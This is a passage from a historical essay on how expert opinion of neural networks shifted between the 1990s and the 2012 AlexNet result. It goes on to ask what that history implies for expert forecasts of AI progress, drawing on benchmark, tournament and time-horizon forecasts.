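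A more basic reply is that a group in Lugano could invent something without most experts elsewhere valuing it or paying attention. Haigh names Schmidhuber's group alongside those in Toronto, New York and Montreal, but still agrees with Metz that neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s.

If Schmidhuber is right, the majority's judgment also looks somewhat worse, because neural networks had a second independent group of supporters. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio amounted to little more than one independent opinion. Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland had its own funders and methods, and little fondness for the other three.

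### New and exciting in Manchester

Haigh found that expert opinion was more uneven than in the familiar story, which treats experts as one group that slowly lost faith. Neural networks seemed new and exciting to computer scientists of the mid-1990s, although those of the late 1970s had considered them old and discredited.

Haigh has a small piece of evidence from 1994, when, as a student, he helped write a profile of the AI group at Manchester University. The group's professor, David Brée, described AI as mostly "thrashing around", with perhaps three "islands of success", of which neural networks were the most recent. Two of the group's seven members worked on them. Another member was so committed to formal logic that he wanted AI to stand for "automated inference". Rereading the profile decades later, Haigh was startled that Brée had considered networks recent, since they go back to the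 1950s.

The profile wasn't influenced by hindsight, though one department in one year can't represent a whole profession. It shows networks entering ordinary computer science teaching at about the time Bell Labs researchers were reporting that SVMs did better on postal digits. A student at Manchester and a reviewer at NIPS could have had opposite impressions of where the subject was heading, each accurate about the people around them.

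Much of the work on neural networks took place in engineering schools, where people called their subject pattern recognition and had never thought of themselves as part of AI. Manchester's two network specialists came from electrical engineering and physics. The fields were still separate in 2011, when Michael Wooldridge chaired the main European AI conference and invited machine-learning specialists onto its program committee, but found that few were interested. By then each side was ignoring the other, and NIPS, the conference that had grown out of neural networks, was on its way to becoming much larger than the AI conference.

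So the claim that "experts dismissed neural networks" is too broad for any single year. It is accurate for leading machine-learning conferences from the late 1990s and for most of computer vision up to 2012, but not for engineers at NCR or HNC, psychologists, or AI lecturers at Manchester in 1994. Still, machine-learning and computer-vision researchers were the people an outsider would most naturally have asked about the future of image recognition.

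### The ideas that did not come back

People tell this story because neural networks succeeded. At the start of 2012, some of the other people now credited with that success still looked mistaken. Understanding AI gives much of the credit for the boom to Fei-Fei Li and to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. A mentor had told Li that she was taking the idea of ImageNet "way too far". The first two ImageNet contests brought only slight progress, and Li began to wonder whether her bet on it had failed.

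Huang had spent heavily on CUDA, software that lets programmers use graphics chips for other calculations. Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008, though the financial crisis must explain part of that. Downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. A historian writing in January 2012 could have cited Li and Huang as examples of people who persisted too long.

One reader of Understanding AI goes further and argues that the conventional wisdom was right, because none of the ingredients worked until someone combined them. This is too generous, because a convolutional network had already read large numbers of bank checks. The argument describes research on photographs more fairly, but anyone forecasting the future of neural networks needed to consider that the missing ingredients might arrive.

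A better test of the experts' judgment would follow everything else they set aside. Haigh's history covers several approaches that had their moment between the 1970s and the 2000s:

| Approach | Its moment | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | A commercial boom in the 1980s | Companies kept rule-based automation under names such as "business logic" |
| Artificial life, which studies self-copying programs that compete and mutate | A 1996 textbook chapter ranked it with symbolic AI and neural networks | It faded as a field, and some of the work moved into biology |
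| Genetic algorithms, which recombine the best of many trial solutions | Fashionable in the 1990s | They remain a tool for optimization |
| Robots that react to their surroundings without planning | Their champion, Rodney Brooks, took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997 | Millions of robot vacuum cleaners |
| Software agents that search and shop for people | Widely expected in the 1990s | The early products failed, but agents built on neural networks now do such work |
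| Statistical language processing | A minority approach at IBM in the 1970s | The mainstream approach by about 1992 |

None of the first four has come back as a leading approach to AI. Software agents came back as a goal, but they are now built with different methods. The list also makes unpopular ideas look more successful than a complete one would, because historians rarely write about approaches that nobody remembers. Expert systems and artificial life faded after a period of enthusiasm, so experts had first made the opposite mistake and overrated them.

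The last row is more troubling for skeptics of neural networks. In the 1970s nearly all AI researchers who worked on language thought a program needed knowledge about the world to understand a sentence. Fred Jelinek's group at IBM instead counted which words tend to follow which in whatever text it could find, including 100 million words of legal documents from IBM's defense against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. Computers got faster, and within about eight years statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules.

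A researcher in 1998 therefore had a recent example, from a neighboring field, of a method that seemed to need impractical amounts of data and computing power and then won when both became cheap. Unpopular ideas generally have a poor record, but those whose main problem is the price of computing may have a much better one. Two cases are too few to estimate how much better.

### What one error in twenty can cost

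A low rate of error can still do a lot of harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts dismiss 20 approaches and one of them later dominates the field. The experts were right 95% of the time. If they had privately given each approach a 5% chance of dominating, they were also perfectly calibrated.

Suppose a serious research program on each approach would have cost $10 million, and a program on the winner would have produced a $1-billion-a-year technology two years earlier.

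- The 19 correct dismissals saved 19 × $10 million = $190 million.
- The one mistaken dismissal saved $10 million and lost $2 billion, a net cost of $1.99 billion.

The single error cost about ten times as much as all the correct decisions saved. Someone who backed all 20 approaches would have wasted money on 19 of them and still come out $1.8 billion ahead.

This result depends heavily on the assumed speedup and the number of dismissed ideas. Backing all 20 costs $200 million, so it pays only if the program speeds up the winner by more than about ten weeks. If the main obstacle was the price of computers, extra research money in 1998 might not have sped it up even that much. With one winner among 1,000 ideas, backing them all would cost $10 billion to gain $2 billion, and the experts would have been right to reject every one.

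Neural networks also had more in their favor than a random approach from the list, because banks were already paying customers. Suppose that 60% of the approaches that eventually dominate have large paying customers ten years earlier, compared with 20% of those that fade (expert systems, for example, had many). Learning that banks were customers should then raise a 5% estimate of the chance that neural networks would dominate to about 14%. A researcher who accepted that estimate could sensibly have worked on something else, but would have had no good reason to tell a student that neural networks had been ruled out.

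## Results from 2006 to 2012 and what they say about the explanations

The banks' experience was good evidence that neural networks could read digits and detect card fraud, but weak evidence that they would work on photographs, speech or text. Researchers tried them on all three between 2006 and 2012, and the order of the results helps to distinguish between the explanations. If data and computing power were the only obstacles, the training methods of the 1980s should have started to outperform other methods once both were plentiful. If theory or habit was the main obstacle, someone willing to try neural networks could have had the same results years earlier.

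### Training one layer at a time

The revival of 2006 began with a method called pretraining. Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, used it to train a network with three hidden layers on the MNIST digits. They trained the bottom layer first, without labels, by repeating four steps:

1. Show the layer an image. Each hidden unit turns on with a probability that depends on its weighted input.
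2. Run the connections backwards, so that the hidden units produce a reconstruction of the image.
3. Let the hidden units respond to the reconstruction.
4. Compare how often each pixel and hidden unit were on together for the real images and for the reconstructions, and change the weight between them in proportion to the difference.

Suppose a pixel and a hidden unit are both on in 60% of the images but only 40% of the reconstructions. With a step size of 0.1, the weight between them rises by 0.02, which makes the combination more common in later reconstructions. Once the layer reproduces the images well, its activity becomes the training data for the next layer. A slower second stage then adjusts all the layers together.

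The network misread 1.25% of the test digits, compared with 1.4% for an SVM and about 1.5% for ordinary networks. None of these methods had built-in knowledge that the inputs were pictures. A skeptic could reasonably have ignored the result. The lead over the SVM was only 15 digits, and by the test that Yadav and Bottou explain, a gap that small is convincing only if the two classifiers shared most of their errors. Cortes and Vapnik had also reported an error rate of 1.1% for an SVM in 1995.

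It was more interesting that a network with three fully connected hidden layers had learned well at all. Hinton, Osindero and Teh even offered a guarantee that, under certain conditions, adding a layer can't lower a bound on how probable the model makes the training data. They admitted that the guarantee didn't hold with the shortcut they used in practice.

In a related experiment that year, a very deep network was trained to compress and reconstruct simple drawings. Without pretraining, it produced the average of the drawings every time, however long it trained. People who saw this naturally concluded that pretraining was what made deep networks possible.

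### Speech recognition changes first

A standard speech recognizer of the 2000s had two main parts. A hidden Markov model modeled which sounds can follow which, and a Gaussian mixture model scored how well each short slice of the recording fitted each possible sound. A neural network could replace the Gaussian mixture model without changes to the rest of the recognizer.

Speech researchers had tried this around 1990 with networks that had a single hidden layer. The gains were too small to seriously challenge Gaussian mixtures, according to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), a joint overview by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. Researchers kept using networks mainly to provide extra features for the standard system.

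At a NIPS workshop in 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Hinton presented much deeper networks, with up to eight hidden layers. The networks were used to identify individual speech sounds, called phones, in TIMIT, a set of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury (2013) write in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* that the result was only slightly better than that of the best previous single system.

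Later results on TIMIT give a similar impression. A six-layer network with pretraining got 22.4% of phones wrong, and one that started from random weights got 23.4% wrong. Earlier rival systems got 24.4% or more wrong, but a conventional system using the latest techniques got only 21.7% wrong. An eight-layer network given less heavily processed sound had the lowest error rate of these, 20.7%. The test had only 192 sentences, and speech researchers knew from experience that improvements on TIMIT often disappear on harder tasks.

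Li Deng of Microsoft had helped build the system that the 2009 network narrowly beat. His laboratory compared the two systems' mistakes and found them very different, which suggested that the network was detecting something the older system missed. Microsoft therefore kept working on neural networks despite the small gain in accuracy.

The big result came two years later. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, tested a deep network on Switchboard, an established benchmark of telephone conversations. The error rate fell from 27.4% of words to 18.5%, a cut of about a third. Hinton and colleagues list the steps in between, all with the same 309 hours of training speech:

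| System | Words wrong |
|---|---|
| Conventional Gaussian mixture system | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer, given one slice of sound | 29.4% |
| The same, with five neighboring slices on each side | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers and about as many weights | 19.6% |
| The same, with better-aligned training labels and fewer weights | 18.5% |

Anyone who saw only the second row would have concluded that networks were worse than the standard method. Adding layers without increasing the number of weights then lowered the error by six percentage points, so the textbooks left out something important by concentrating on networks with a single hidden layer. Pretraining contributed less than one point.

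Other groups soon made gains of varying sizes. IBM cut the error rate on broadcast news only slightly, from 18.8% to 17.5%. Google's network for voice input on phones had an error rate of 12.3%, against 16.0% for a conventional system that had trained on more data. On YouTube videos, the error rate was 47.6% with a network and 52.3% with a conventional system.

These results are evidence against a shortage of data as the explanation in speech recognition. The Switchboard recordings date from the early 1990s, and researchers had been training conventional systems on them for years.

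### Plain backpropagation on graphics cards

In 2010 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Luca Gambardella and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Lugano, built a digit recognizer without pretraining or convolution, which other people thought a good one needed. They trained an ordinary network with as many as five hidden layers by backpropagation on a graphics card, continually supplying it with newly distorted digits. Its error rate on MNIST was 0.35%.

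Cireşan's network made 35 errors, only about five fewer than Simard and colleagues' convolutional network of 2003, so the record itself meant little. Their ordinary network, which had one hidden layer and was also trained on elastic distortions, is the more informative comparison. It made about 70 errors, so far more computing, more layers and more distorted digits had halved the error rate of a method from 1986.

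The same laboratory then turned to convolutional networks. In 2011 it entered a contest to recognize 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with about 39,000 photographs for training and about 12,600 for testing. Its entry combined the outputs of several networks and got about 99.5% of the signs right. People who took the same test averaged about 98.8%, and the best entry that didn't use neural networks, a random forest, got about 96%.

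Traffic signs are an easy case for vision, because governments design them to be told apart, and the photographs were already cropped around each sign. But in a June 2013 talk, *Scene Understanding With Deep Learning*, LeCun listed other tasks on which convolutional networks were the best method. By his dates, they included tracing neurons in brain images (2009) and recognizing house numbers, human actions in films and dividing cancer cells (all 2011). These all came before the 2012 ImageNet result, though LeCun was choosing examples that favored his own method.

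### A language result with few followers

Ronan Collobert and Jason Weston, at the research laboratory of the Japanese company NEC, tried something similar for language in 2008. Language researchers normally designed separate features for each task, such as labeling parts of speech or working out who did what to whom. Collobert and Weston trained one network on several of these tasks together.

The network was also trained on a large amount of unlabeled text from Wikipedia. It was trained to score a short run of words higher than the same run with its middle word replaced by a random one. In the process it learned a list of numbers for each word, and words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. Because nobody had to label the text, training data was almost unlimited.

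The machine-learning conference ICML published the paper and gave it an award for lasting influence ten years later. Most language researchers didn't adopt its approach for years, partly because the scores gave those with working systems little reason to switch. In a fuller version from 2011, the network labeled parts of speech with 97.3% accuracy, against 97.2% for a strong conventional system. It was about two points worse at identifying who did what to whom.

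Learning from unlabeled data mattered far more here than in speech or vision, so supporters of networks who were excited about unsupervised learning in those years were right about at least this area.

### How ImageNet came to exist

Before Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, she had built Caltech 101, a well-known set of 9,000 photographs in 101 categories. Understanding AI reports that she learned from that project that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. So she had some evidence for her bet on a larger set.

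The vision scientist Irving Biederman had estimated that people recognize about 30,000 kinds of object. Li took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words, and removed verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns until about 22,000 nouns for countable things remained. Her team would find candidate pictures with an image search engine, and people would check them.

Fei-Fei Li first planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to check the images for ImageNet, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, cut that to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set.

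The main vision conference accepted the paper in 2009, but as a poster instead of a talk. To attract attention, Li started an annual contest with 1,000 of the categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Entrants could give five guesses for each photograph, and were marked wrong only if none of the five matched the correct label.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with the convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (reprinted 2017), reports an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had 26.2%.

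AlexNet had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It had 60 million weights, about a thousand times as many as LeCun's 1998 document-reading network. Its input was the colors of the pixels, and its first layer learned 96 small filters, many of which responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of color. Training went through the 1.2 million photographs roughly 90 times and took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which sold for about $500 each when new.

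Part of the winning margin came from extra training data and from averaging. The 15.3% error rate was achieved by averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, with 15 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. Five networks that used only the contest's photographs had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single one had 18.2%, which was still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

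The lead also held on an older version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, where a slightly larger network had an error rate of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

AI Impacts, in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, found that AlexNet was not more than ten years ahead of the trend in the contest. The best error rate on the 2010 test photographs fell by 2.5 points in a year, from 28.2% in the 2010 contest to 25.7% in work published in 2011. At that rate, hand-designed features would have needed about another three and a half years to match AlexNet's 17.0%. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two results, and the runner-up's score in 2012 suggests that progress with hand-designed features was slowing down.

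### Were the old algorithms enough?

Cireşan's results on handwritten digits suggest that the training methods of the 1980s needed only faster computers and more data. AlexNet fits this explanation less well, because it also depended on two newer techniques, rectified linear units and dropout.

The first was the rectified unit, which replaces the S-shaped function with max(0, x), so a negative total gives 0 and a positive one passes through unchanged. The shallow slope of the S-curve weakened the error signal at every layer, but an active rectified unit has a slope of 1 and doesn't weaken it. In a test on small photographs, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a 25% training error six times as fast as one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using S-shaped units.

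The second was dropout. Each time the network processes a training image, every hidden unit in the layers that use dropout has a 50% chance of being switched off. Units therefore can't depend on particular other units being active, so each has to learn something useful in many combinations. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted badly.

The theorists' concern about overfitting was partly justified. Krizhevsky and colleagues had 1.2 million labeled photographs with which to set their network's 60 million weights. Each label, chosen from 1,000, supplies about 10 bits of information, so the labels supplied about 12 million bits in total. To reduce overfitting, they used dropout and trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs. A network this large did tend to overfit, as the skeptics expected, but that was not a good reason to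 avoid building one.

More computing could have replaced much of the new technique. At the rate of hardware progress that Simard and colleagues reported in 2003, computers become six times faster in about four years. Krizhevsky and colleagues also measured several smaller refinements. Splitting a larger network across two cards cut the error rate by 1.2 points, making neighboring units compete cut it by another 1.2, and overlapping the regions that the network summarizes cut it by 0.3. If these effects are additive, AlexNet without any of them would have had an error rate of about 19.7% on the 2010 photographs, still six points lower than the best rival's. Krizhevsky and colleagues gave no such figure for dropout, which may have been harder to do without.

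Pretraining, the technique that had revived the field, turned out to be mostly unnecessary. Deng and colleagues write that with plenty of labeled data, it mainly brings the starting weights to about the right scale, which simpler methods can also do. AlexNet's designers used no unsupervised pretraining, although they still expected it to help.

From 2006 until about 2010, Hinton and his allies shared one of their critics' mistaken beliefs, that backpropagation from random starting weights could not train a deep network well. Hinton and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that this method "works much better than had been thought". The skeptics' version of the belief is easier to forgive because Hinton and his allies held it too, despite having the strongest motive to test it.

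### Could somebody have done it by 2005?

The amount of computing behind AlexNet is fairly easy to estimate. LeCun's slides give 832 million multiplications and additions, in pairs, for one image to pass through the network. Working backwards to find the weight changes takes roughly twice as much again, which brings the total to about 2.5 billion pairs. Training used 1.2 million images 90 times, or 108 million in all:

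108 million × 2.5 billion = 2.7 × 10^17 pairs, or about 5.4 × 10^17 operations.

The 2006 digit network was trained on an ordinary 3 GHz processor, which could do at most about 12 billion operations a second. If it ran at a third of that speed in practice, it would have needed about 1,600 days to train AlexNet.

A second estimate starts from the graphics cards. Two cards running for five and a half days is 11 card-days. Hinton and colleagues put the speedup from a graphics card at between 10 and 100 times, so an ordinary processor of 2012 would have needed 110 to 1,100 days. At the rate of processor improvement given by Simard and colleagues, processors in 2005 were about 20 times slower than those of 2012, so one would have needed roughly 2,300 to 23,000 days.

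To finish in three months, a group would have needed between 17 and 250 processors working with perfect efficiency. If sharing the work wasted half the effort and each processor cost $1,500, including its share of a server, the hardware would have cost between $50,000 and $800,000. Ten full-sized attempts run at the same time would have cost up to $8 million, which is within the range of estimates for ten years of CIFAR's program.

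Microsoft or Google could have paid that in 2005, but money would not have solved every problem, because dividing one network among many machines was hard. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues still called this difficulty the biggest disadvantage of deep networks.

Assembling the photographs was a further obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The contest used only about a tenth of ImageNet, so if Princeton undergraduates would have needed 18 years to check the full set, they could have checked a contest-sized set in about two. A group that started in 2003 might have finished by 2005, if it could find enough pictures. Jitendra Malik, in Communications of the ACM, credits photo-sharing sites such as Flickr with making these collections possible, and Flickr opened only in 2004.

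Speech would have been much easier. The first deep network to succeed on a large vocabulary transcribed spoken searches for Microsoft's Bing and was trained on just 24 hours of speech. It got 69.6% of sentences completely right, compared with 63.8% for a strong conventional system. The network had five hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 19 million weights. At 100 slices of sound per second, 24 hours is 8.6 million slices. Twenty passes through them take about 2 × 10^16 operations, which would have taken a single 2005 processor about two months.

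These estimates are all for a group that already knew what to build. A real group would have tried many networks that failed, and each failure might have taken two months on that one processor. Slow hardware is therefore a good excuse for a doctoral student but a poor one for a large company or a speech laboratory with a room full of computers, so it doesn't fully explain why nobody had a working deep speech recognizer by 2005. Researchers' discouragement with the shallow networks of the 1990s is a better explanation.

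For photographs, the shortage of data and computing power explains much more. A project on the scale of AlexNet was possible by about 2005 to 2007, but it would have been expensive, and only someone who already believed in it would have taken the risk. Graphics cards then cut the price to about $1,000, so two students and their supervisor could try it without having to persuade anyone.

### When the evidence was strong enough

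The table illustrates when an attentive outsider should have changed their mind about neural networks. It assumes that at the start of 2006 they gave networks a 10% chance of becoming the leading method for both speech and images within ten years. Each piece of news then multiplies the odds by a factor, which is how many times likelier that news would be if networks were going to become the leading method than if they were not. The factors are invented, but they are larger for bigger gains on harder benchmarks.

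| News | Factor | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2006: pretrained network roughly ties with SVMs on digits | 1.5 | 14% |
| 2009: deep network slightly ahead on phones | 2 | 25% |
| 2010: plain deep network halves the error rate on digits | 1.5 | 33% |
| Summer 2011: networks beat people on traffic signs | 2 | 50% |
| Summer 2011: errors on Switchboard fall by a third | 5 | 83% |
| October 2012: AlexNet | 10 | 98% |

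With these numbers, the outsider starts to favor neural networks in the second half of 2011, a year before the ImageNet result. The Switchboard result gets a large factor because the benchmark was old and difficult, the gain was very large, and the experiment came from a company with no history of defending neural networks. The traffic-sign result came from an unrelated laboratory in another field.

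The starting point matters a lot. Someone who began at 1% would have reached only 31% by the end of 2011 and 82% after AlexNet's ImageNet result. Someone that skeptical could fairly have waited for that result, but would have needed a good reason to start at 1% when banks were already using the method.

Specialists in different fields changed their minds at different times. In his slides, LeCun dated the end of the old approach to 2011 in speech and 2012 in object recognition. In June 2013 he described deep learning as the hottest topic in both fields but only "becoming hot" in language. The Stanford language researcher Christopher Manning wrote in 2015 that the full force of deep learning had reached his field's main conferences that year.

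Speech researchers could see the gain in the one number they had always cared about, and they could get it by replacing a single component. Deng and colleagues stress that the program for turning the scores into words stayed largely the same. Vision researchers had to give up the features many of them had spent a decade designing, and LeCun thought this was why some resisted neural networks. In language research, the early gains were too small to justify the trouble of switching.

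People outside the field mostly took notice of neural networks only after the networks succeeded in computer vision. Speech researchers had their breakthrough more than a year before The New York Times reported on deep learning in November 2012. The Times article, quoted by VentureBeat, mentioned speech, vision and drug design together. Hinton told WNYC Studios, in *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, that success in vision "opened the floodgates".

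### What changed the skeptics' minds

Malik is the clearest case of a named skeptic who changed his mind, because he had told Hinton beforehand that the test would be the field's own real-world data sets. He hadn't named a score, so he could have disputed a narrow win, but a lead of about ten points left little room for that. He then helped test whether the success carried over to object detection.

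His opinions about theory also changed. By 2017 he thought that deeper networks generally worked better and that fears of overfitting were "overblown". He was content for experimenters to continue without waiting for theorists to find out why training works so reliably. Twenty years earlier, the lack of an explanation had been one of the main arguments for preferring SVMs.

Fei-Fei Li had no dispute with Hinton, but she had thought neural networks were obsolete. As the contest's organizer, she saw the scores early, and her first reaction was disbelief. She had a baby at home in California and had planned to skip the workshop in Florence, but the result persuaded her to make the twenty-hour journey.

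The results persuaded Malik and Fei-Fei Li without a theorem or a new argument because both already trusted the test. Malik's field had always used such data, and Li had built the test. The same may be true of Li Deng at Microsoft, who could compare the network's mistakes with those of a system he knew in detail.

Krizhevsky and colleagues begin their 2017 prologue with the rejection of LeCun's scene-parsing paper, a decision they clearly still resented. In their more generous epilogue, they call the vision community's response to AlexNet "impressive" because most vision researchers switched to deep networks within a year or two. They also credit Li's team with the "essential missing ingredient", a labeled dataset large enough to show what the networks could do.

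## What the episode implies for expert forecasts of AI timelines

In 2012 skeptics of neural networks changed their minds about which method was best at recognizing photographs. Governments and companies now ask AI researchers a much harder question, which is when AI will match human professionals at nearly all their work. People who cite the history of neural networks in that debate draw three different lessons from it:

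- Experts are slow to see progress, so AI will arrive sooner than they say.
- Experts err in both directions, so their middle estimate can stand, but the range around it should be much wider.
- Experts are poor judges of methods, so forecasters should extend measured trends and pay less attention to opinion.

One episode isn't enough to show which lesson is right. But since 2021 forecasters have attached dates and probabilities to AI progress, which the experts of 1995 to 2012 rarely did. Many of those dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be checked.

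### Forecasts that were too slow

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from high school competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
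| Recognizing actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing small photographs altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH. The best system had scored 6.9% when they began, and they expected a little over 50% by 2025. Steinhardt wrote at the time that even this was much faster than he had expected. AI systems reached that level in less than a year, so Steinhardt, the expert, would have done worse than the forecasters he hired. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% on MMLU by 2023, although a perfect score is out of reach because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

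In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and AI specialists 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The typical specialist had expected it around 2030 and the typical superforecaster around 2035.

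Events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone doesn't prove that the specialists were overconfident. It does favor their forecast over the superforecasters' by nearly four to one. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the specialists were closer, so anyone who stopped listening to them because of this result would probably have made a worse forecast.

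The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026, in 88 hours. The experts had thought a solution by 2040 more likely than not, so they were wrong mainly about the date. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over fifteen years is about 6% a year, and the solution came within the first year.

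The panel also forecast the "time horizon", which the evaluation organization METR uses to measure the difficulty of tasks AI can do. A model with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

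The experts took the trend into account, but they may have used an old one. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had put the doubling time at 196.5 days, or six and a half months, over the whole period it covered, but at only 130.8 days since 2023. Extending the more recent pace would have given 5.8 hours.

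This evidence supports the view that experts are slow to recognize progress, but the questions are far from a random sample. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, and companies then compete to raise the scores. Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer or a grader can check, which makes them easier to train on. In Steinhardt's table, progress fell short of the forecast only on resistance to altered images, which few companies were advertising.

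### Forecasts that were too fast

The founders of AI made the opposite mistake. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old predictions to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent" machine in about 1994, so over eight years he had pushed his date back by about sixteen years.

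Some of the best-known examples of overoptimistic AI forecasts are unfair. Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it, and the same article got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

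The profession as a whole was more cautious than its most famous members. Muehlhauser describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, in which 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong. The 50 years ended in 2022, so by most definitions the largest group was right.

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from earlier failures. A researcher in 1998 who corrected for the last big mistake would have become even more skeptical of ambitious claims, including those for neural networks. Anybody who wants to correct today's forecasts for the mistakes of 1995 to 2012 should worry that the correction could likewise make them less accurate.

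Geoffrey Hinton was right about neural networks but made a mistaken forecast about radiology. In November 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Both periods have ended, and hospitals still train radiologists. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

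Neural networks did become very good at reading many kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors on which scans to order, deal with conditions too rare to appear often in training data, and take legal responsibility for the result. Hinton knew more than almost anyone about how well networks could learn to read images, but he had no special knowledge of how hospitals work. Many vision researchers had similarly extrapolated too far, but pessimistically, when they concluded from networks' results on small benchmarks that they would never do well on large ones.

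Recent forecasters have also expected too much. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that he had found reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had one of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without very large jumps.

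There is evidence for errors in both directions, so a wider range looks sensible. But a range can become so wide that nobody can fault it or use it to plan. For example, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, said in 1977 that the field would need conceptual breakthroughs and that success would take five to 500 years.

### Forecasting from trends

In 1998, when neural networks were close to their least popular, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon asked when computers would match the brain. His reasoning in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* ran roughly like this:

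1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million places, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 trillion.
4. At the pace of the time, cheap computers would get there in the 2020s.

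The hardware forecast was very close for one made 24 years ahead. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for about $1,600 that could do some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, although arithmetic operations aren't quite the same as instructions.

Moravec's calculation left out the computation needed for training. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take a computer doing 100 trillion operations a second more than 6,000 years. The calculation also did not show which method would make good use of the hardware, or where the training data would come from.

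By Moravec's account, the computing power available to a typical AI program hardly grew from 1960 to 1990, because researchers moved from a few shared machines to many cheap ones. A whole generation therefore judged neural networks and other methods on nearly constant hardware. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), also wrote in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that most AI researchers had worked as if computing power were constant. He argued that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of the task, and gave chess, Go, speech and vision as examples.

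Sutton's rule would have been useful in 1998, since it favors learned features over hand-designed ones. But it gives no dates, and applying it takes judgment. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton doubted that large language models were a good example of his lesson, because they depend heavily on human-written text. Many other researchers consider them the best example.

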